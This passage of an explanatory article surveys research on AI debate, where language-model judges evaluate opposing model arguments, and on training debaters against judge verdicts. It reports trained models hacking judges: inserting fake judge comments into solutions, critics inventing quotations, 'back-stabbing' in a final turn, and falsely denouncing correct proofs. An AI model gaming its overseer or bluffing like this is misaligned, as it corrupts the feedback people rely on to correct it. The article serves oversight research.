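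Laddha and colleagues also had three judges criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own for up to five rounds. This lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried, whether the judges were different models or copies of the same one. Neither of these studies used verdicts on debates between opposing sides, so the exact correlations may differ there. But the judges of a debate all read the same speeches, which is one more reason for them to make the same mistakes.

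### When one person can show the others

Psychologists have often found that groups do much better than their members would alone. A standard puzzle, the Wason selection task, shows four cards, marked for example A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most choose A, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't need to be turned over because the rule allows any letter behind it.

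In an experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu (2007), 9% of individuals and 50% of groups solved this puzzle. Hugo Mercier and colleagues (2016) reported 20% for individuals and 63% for groups. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found an even larger difference, and concluded that the groups succeeded by reasoning together, not through imitation or pressure.

No vote could produce these results. If each of five people has a 20% chance of solving the puzzle, a majority will be right only 6% of the time. But if anyone who finds the answer can convince the rest, the group fails only when all five miss it:

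P(group right) = 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67%.

Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". It could arise just because the most confident person gets their way and happens to be right. To test this, Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave individuals arguments against their own answers to problems of this kind. Many changed to the correct answer. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only see one another's answers.

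The chat rooms, where discussion didn't help, seem to contradict this, but the people there were discussing historical and technical facts rather than a puzzle. Someone who has understood the card problem can say, "Suppose there's an E behind the 7," and the others can work out the rest themselves, whereas someone who believes that the United States banned supersonic flights can only repeat what the debater said. The chat rooms also opened after the debate, so the judges had already read the best arguments that two strong models could find for each side and may have had little left to tell each other.

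Model panels also lack variety among their members, which matters because someone has to find the right answer before it can spread. If one of five people solves the card puzzle, the other four can learn the answer from that person. Five copies of a model will usually all solve it or all miss it.

Whether a panel should talk therefore depends on whether a judge who knows the answer can prove it to the others. In the prime-counting debate, only one of seven judges would need to notice that 51 is 3 × 17, because she could show the other six. If the dispute is about Concorde and nobody may look it up, a judge who remembers seeing it take off can't prove that she did, and her vote would count the same as anyone else's.

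## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Most of the debaters discussed so far were not trained on the judges' verdicts. In OpenAI's original proposal, the verdict is a reward, and a model that receives it many thousands of times will change how it argues. It may become more truthful because true answers are easier to defend, or it may learn which misleading arguments persuade its judge.

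A fixed set of debates can't show which of these will happen, because it contains only arguments that the models already tend to write. Suppose a judge accepts every answer that contains a certain odd phrase, and half of all others. If the phrase appears in one answer in a thousand, it will barely affect the results of a test on a fixed set. Now suppose each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. The odds of seeing the phrase double each round, so it appears in about half of the answers after 10 rounds and in 97% after 15. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose with their debaters' ratings, but those debaters chose among at most 32 drafts, which would usually not have contained such a phrase.

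Judge hacking is easy to produce without an opponent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems. The only reward was another model's judgment, and that model was given each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smaller model (half a billion parameters) over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
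|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally harder to fool, but no judge made either model detectably more accurate. In one answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the larger model worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model improved by about five points. The smaller one still didn't detectably improve, so the judges don't fully explain its failure to improve, though they do seem to have caused the steep falls.

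### Better debaters, slightly better verdicts

An early attempt by Anthropic to train debaters did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues were the first to achieve a gain, in hidden-text debates about short stories. Their debater, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, wrote two speeches at each turn. They continued the debate from each speech and trained the model towards the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

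This training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy in debates between identical copies rose by four points. Similar training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge sided with them about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultants mostly repeated their own quotations.

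Four points is a small gain for such a large increase in skill. The debaters also had an honest way to win, because a program verified their quotations. Since the researchers assigned the answers, training could improve only the arguments. A developer who trains a model with debate wants the model's answers to improve, and a test of that has to let the debaters choose their answers.

### Selecting from a tree of debates

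*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) let the proposer choose its answer and used best-of-N as a cheap substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced a tree of 50,000 complete debates and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

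With the whole tree in hand, the researchers could put as much pressure as they liked on each player without generating anything new. With *n* random draws from *N* solutions, repeats allowed, the chance of keeping the solution ranked *r* from the bottom is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The best of 50 solutions therefore has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The ranking is reversed for the critic, because its goal is a low judge's score for the solution.

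An invented example with two solutions and two critiques of each shows what a critic can change:

| Solution | Score with no critique | Scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but polished | 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Right but terse | 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Selecting with the judge alone, without a critic, picks the wrong solution. With an ordinary critic, who is equally likely to make either critique, the right solution wins by 0.6 to 0.5. A critic who always makes the more damaging critique widens the margin to 0.6 against 0.2 but doesn't change which solution wins.

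The real results were similar. On ten programming problems, selecting solutions against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On logic puzzles, selection against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal hurt, and letting the proposer think longer worked better than either. Selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference on any of the three tasks.

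This last result is weaker than it sounds. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as selection became stricter. The "ordinary" critic also had an advantage over a single critic, because the researchers averaged the judge's scores over all 50 critiques of a solution. A follow-up comment on the study attributes most of the benefit to this averaging.

Other evidence favours training the critic. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a writer and a critic together on factual text and computer code, and found that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one. Best-of-N can't settle whether training helps, because it selects separately for each question and so misses any lesson or trick that a trained critic can carry from one question to the next.

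One of the programming problems illustrates what selecting a critic can reward. A walker starts at the centre of a star with *N* arms, each *M* points long, and moves at random until it has visited every point. The program must calculate the average number of steps. The proposed solution used the formula *N* × *M* × (*N* × *M* + *N* − 1), which matches the example in the problem but is wrong in general. For two arms of one point each, it gives 6. The true average is 5, because the walker takes one step out, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other point.

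In a weak critique, the critic tried this case, miscalculated the average as 6, and concluded that the formula had matched by accident. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic miscalculated the average as 4 and declared the formula refuted, and the judge then gave the solution a 0% chance. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail in this case, but the judge didn't catch the critic's miscalculation. A critic could announce a counterexample just as confidently when the program is correct.

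### A weaker judge and a stronger model

Google DeepMind ran a full training experiment, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on another model's verdicts, as Wang did. The experiment trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them, and the model being trained started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

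In each debate, one copy of the model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy, the critic, read it and replied in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Both could reason privately first. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers trained a single model on the results from both roles. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

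To detect judge hacking, they tracked the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) between the verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for incorrect solutions. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 72 of these and 15 of the 25 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 82% and its MCC is 0.46. If the model then learns to fool the judge, so that it accepts 74 correct solutions and 23 incorrect ones, its accuracy falls only to 76%, but its MCC falls to 0.17.

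| What the model was rewarded for | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, which is only two points. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed up. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that gets worse after its peak is hard to use safely. The judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

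Some of that difference may come from slower training. To keep debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. But slower training probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because both roles seemed to have stopped improving against each other by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy still didn't collapse afterwards.

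The model also learned different habits with and without a critic. Without one, it began to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions, doing so in about 90% of them by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the model didn't do this, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In that setup, the judge went through both the solution and the critique carefully, one of the two conditions Elasky and colleagues proposed for debate to help.

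Tricks like these may spread because the same trick works on every problem. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems, but the model trained on the judge's votes lost less of its reward. Learning to fool a judge seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics.

Asking the judge to compare solutions didn't help either. In a preliminary test without a critic, the model hacked the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it judged one at a time. The judge preferred some solutions for reasons other than correctness, so comparing answers doesn't protect against hacking unless someone points out what is wrong with them.

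### How far the critic can be trusted

The critic hacked the judge too. In the early runs without a word limit, its long critiques won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

Even with the limit, the critic was not reliably honest. In most runs, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It often did so at first, but it received no reward for agreeing and eventually almost stopped. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled about whether a problem involved real or complex numbers.

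The researchers then weakened the judge by not letting it reason privately and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic now invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer rebut the critic helped a great deal, although the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. The weakened judge with rebuttals produced a model almost as accurate as the normal judge had produced without them. Rebuttals had added little in most earlier experiments, perhaps because the critics in those experiments had less practice at bluffing.

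In another test, the instructions told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes revealing this in remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, it ignored the instruction and was about as accurate as usual. The incentive to be right can therefore override an instruction to deceive, but a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training would be a harder test.

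A further experiment suggests that the judge limits how well debate works. The researchers trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. The rules may add to the difficulty. The judge must decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end with the right number, so finding a faulty step isn't enough. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself.

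### More accurate answers from a judge that gets worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with less encouraging results for the critics. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model debated contest maths problems before an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. The proposer's accuracy improved more than that of a model trained without a critic. But in the longer format, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps.

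The critic had learned to denounce every solution in strong language, for example by insisting that a complete proof was incomplete. When it had two turns, it often agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab". The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

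Answers can improve while verdicts get worse, as they did here, provided the judge is still more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the incorrect ones. Its verdicts are right only 35% of the time, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded. Wells and colleagues' training method also subtracted the average reward for eight attempts at a problem from the reward for each, so harshness towards all eight cancelled out. If the judge rejects everything, all eight attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing.

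The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Largely within the model's ability |
| Private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
| Critic's reply | At most 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last word | Critic, or proposer in the three-turn format | Critic |
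| Judge's verdicts over time | Mostly stable | Rejected more correct solutions |

Wells and colleagues blame the critic's behaviour on two rules: the critic is rewarded only for winning, and it speaks last. These rules can't be the whole cause, because both also applied in Google DeepMind's main experiment, where the judge remained reliable. The word limit probably helped, and the difficulty of the problems may matter as well. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, a critic can win honestly in only one debate in twenty and can win the rest only with false objections. The share it can win honestly rises to one in four if the proposer is right 75% of the time.

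Wells and colleagues describe their results as signs of life. They ran each format once and put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

Whether a dishonest critic matters depends on what the developer uses after training. The Google DeepMind team writes in its account of the experiment that it discards the critic and uses only the proposer's first answer. The critic is allowed to lie, like a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt, as long as the pressure improves the proposer's answers. However, the proposer and the critic are the same model, so training also rewards that model for bluffing. The team leaves the broader effect of debate on deception to later work.

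### What debaters can learn from verdicts

The models in both of those experiments learned to win, but in Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate, the prover barely changed during training. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better than the smaller one.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat learning from a judge's verdicts as a problem of *online learning*, in which a learner answers questions one at a time and tries to make few mistakes in total. In each round, a proposer answers a new yes-or-no question and exchanges arguments with a responder. Both then see the judge's verdict, but never the true answer. At the start, they know only a set of rules that the judge might be following. The judge's actual rule determines the true answer, which is the one that a perfect proposer could defend against every reply.

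The difficulty of a problem is its *debate learning dimension*, *d*. This is the smallest number of mistakes that two cooperating debaters can guarantee not to exceed, however unfavourable the questions and the judge's rule, if they don't choose at random. If *d* is 3, some strategy never makes more than three mistakes, however long the sequence of questions, and no strategy can promise two. Formally, Lechner and colleagues draw a tree of everything that could happen and define

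d = max over trees, min over paths, max over h, of m(h, path).

A path is one sequence of questions, arguments and verdicts. Each *h* is a possible set of true answers that fits the verdicts on that path, and *m* counts the proposer's answers that would be wrong if *h* were correct. The last maximum is there because the debaters never find out which *h* is correct.

In this model, rewarding the responder for winning can leave the proposer giving wrong answers. A responder loses every round against a perfect proposer, whatever it does. If we judge responders by their worst possible record, they all score the same, including one that helps the proposer win with a wrong answer. In one example, such a responder leaves the proposer wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. If we instead count only the losses the responder could have avoided, the proposer makes 1.5 mistakes in total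 in the same example.

Even with that correction, opposed debaters can fail where cooperating ones succeed. In Lechner and colleagues' example, the judge always rules correctly on one special question, whose answer the debaters don't know at first. The debaters know that the answer to every other question is "no", but the proposer must support it with one of two arguments. On each of these questions, one argument always wins and the other loses to a good reply, but which one wins varies between questions without any pattern.

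Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they learn the answer to the special question from the first verdict on it. An opposed proposer inevitably loses half of the ordinary debates, even though it answers every one correctly. Judged by its worst record, a strategy that loses half of its debates is therefore as good as any other, and it can keep answering the special question wrongly half the time. The example is artificial, but it shows that learning to win can be a separate task from learning what is true.

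It would be hard to act on this just by telling debaters to cooperate. The objective of the cooperating debaters in the theorem is to make as few mistakes as possible, and a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't reward debaters for meeting it.

The theory also covers judges who make errors. If at most *k* verdicts are wrong, then for every *d* there are problems on which every learner makes on the order of *kd* mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average. Suppose *d* is 20 and the judge gets 50 of 10,000 verdicts wrong. Then *kd* is 1,000, so a judge with an error rate of 0.5% could leave the debaters wrong about 10% of the time, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from *k* errors, the number of mistakes can stay close to *k*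 over a long sequence.

These are worst cases, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. The debaters also know nothing about the answers except what they can infer from the verdicts and the set of possible rules. Language models start with a lot of knowledge, which may be why Wells and colleagues' proposer could improve under a judge that was often wrong. The theorem is more worrying for questions on which the model knows little and learns mainly from the verdicts.

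### From experiments to released models

No laboratory appears to have reported using debate to train a released model. Google DeepMind presents its work as research. It found that debate needed more training steps than the method without a critic and made the software more complicated. Its researchers expect developers to use current models as judges when they train the next generation, especially on tasks such as open-ended research, where no program can check the answer.

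They want to test debate on such tasks next, and suggest using a stronger judge that is kept out of training instead of an answer key. The same misleading arguments might also fool that judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against one judge, without debate, learned to produce misleading outputs that also scored highly with a stronger judge and on common benchmarks.
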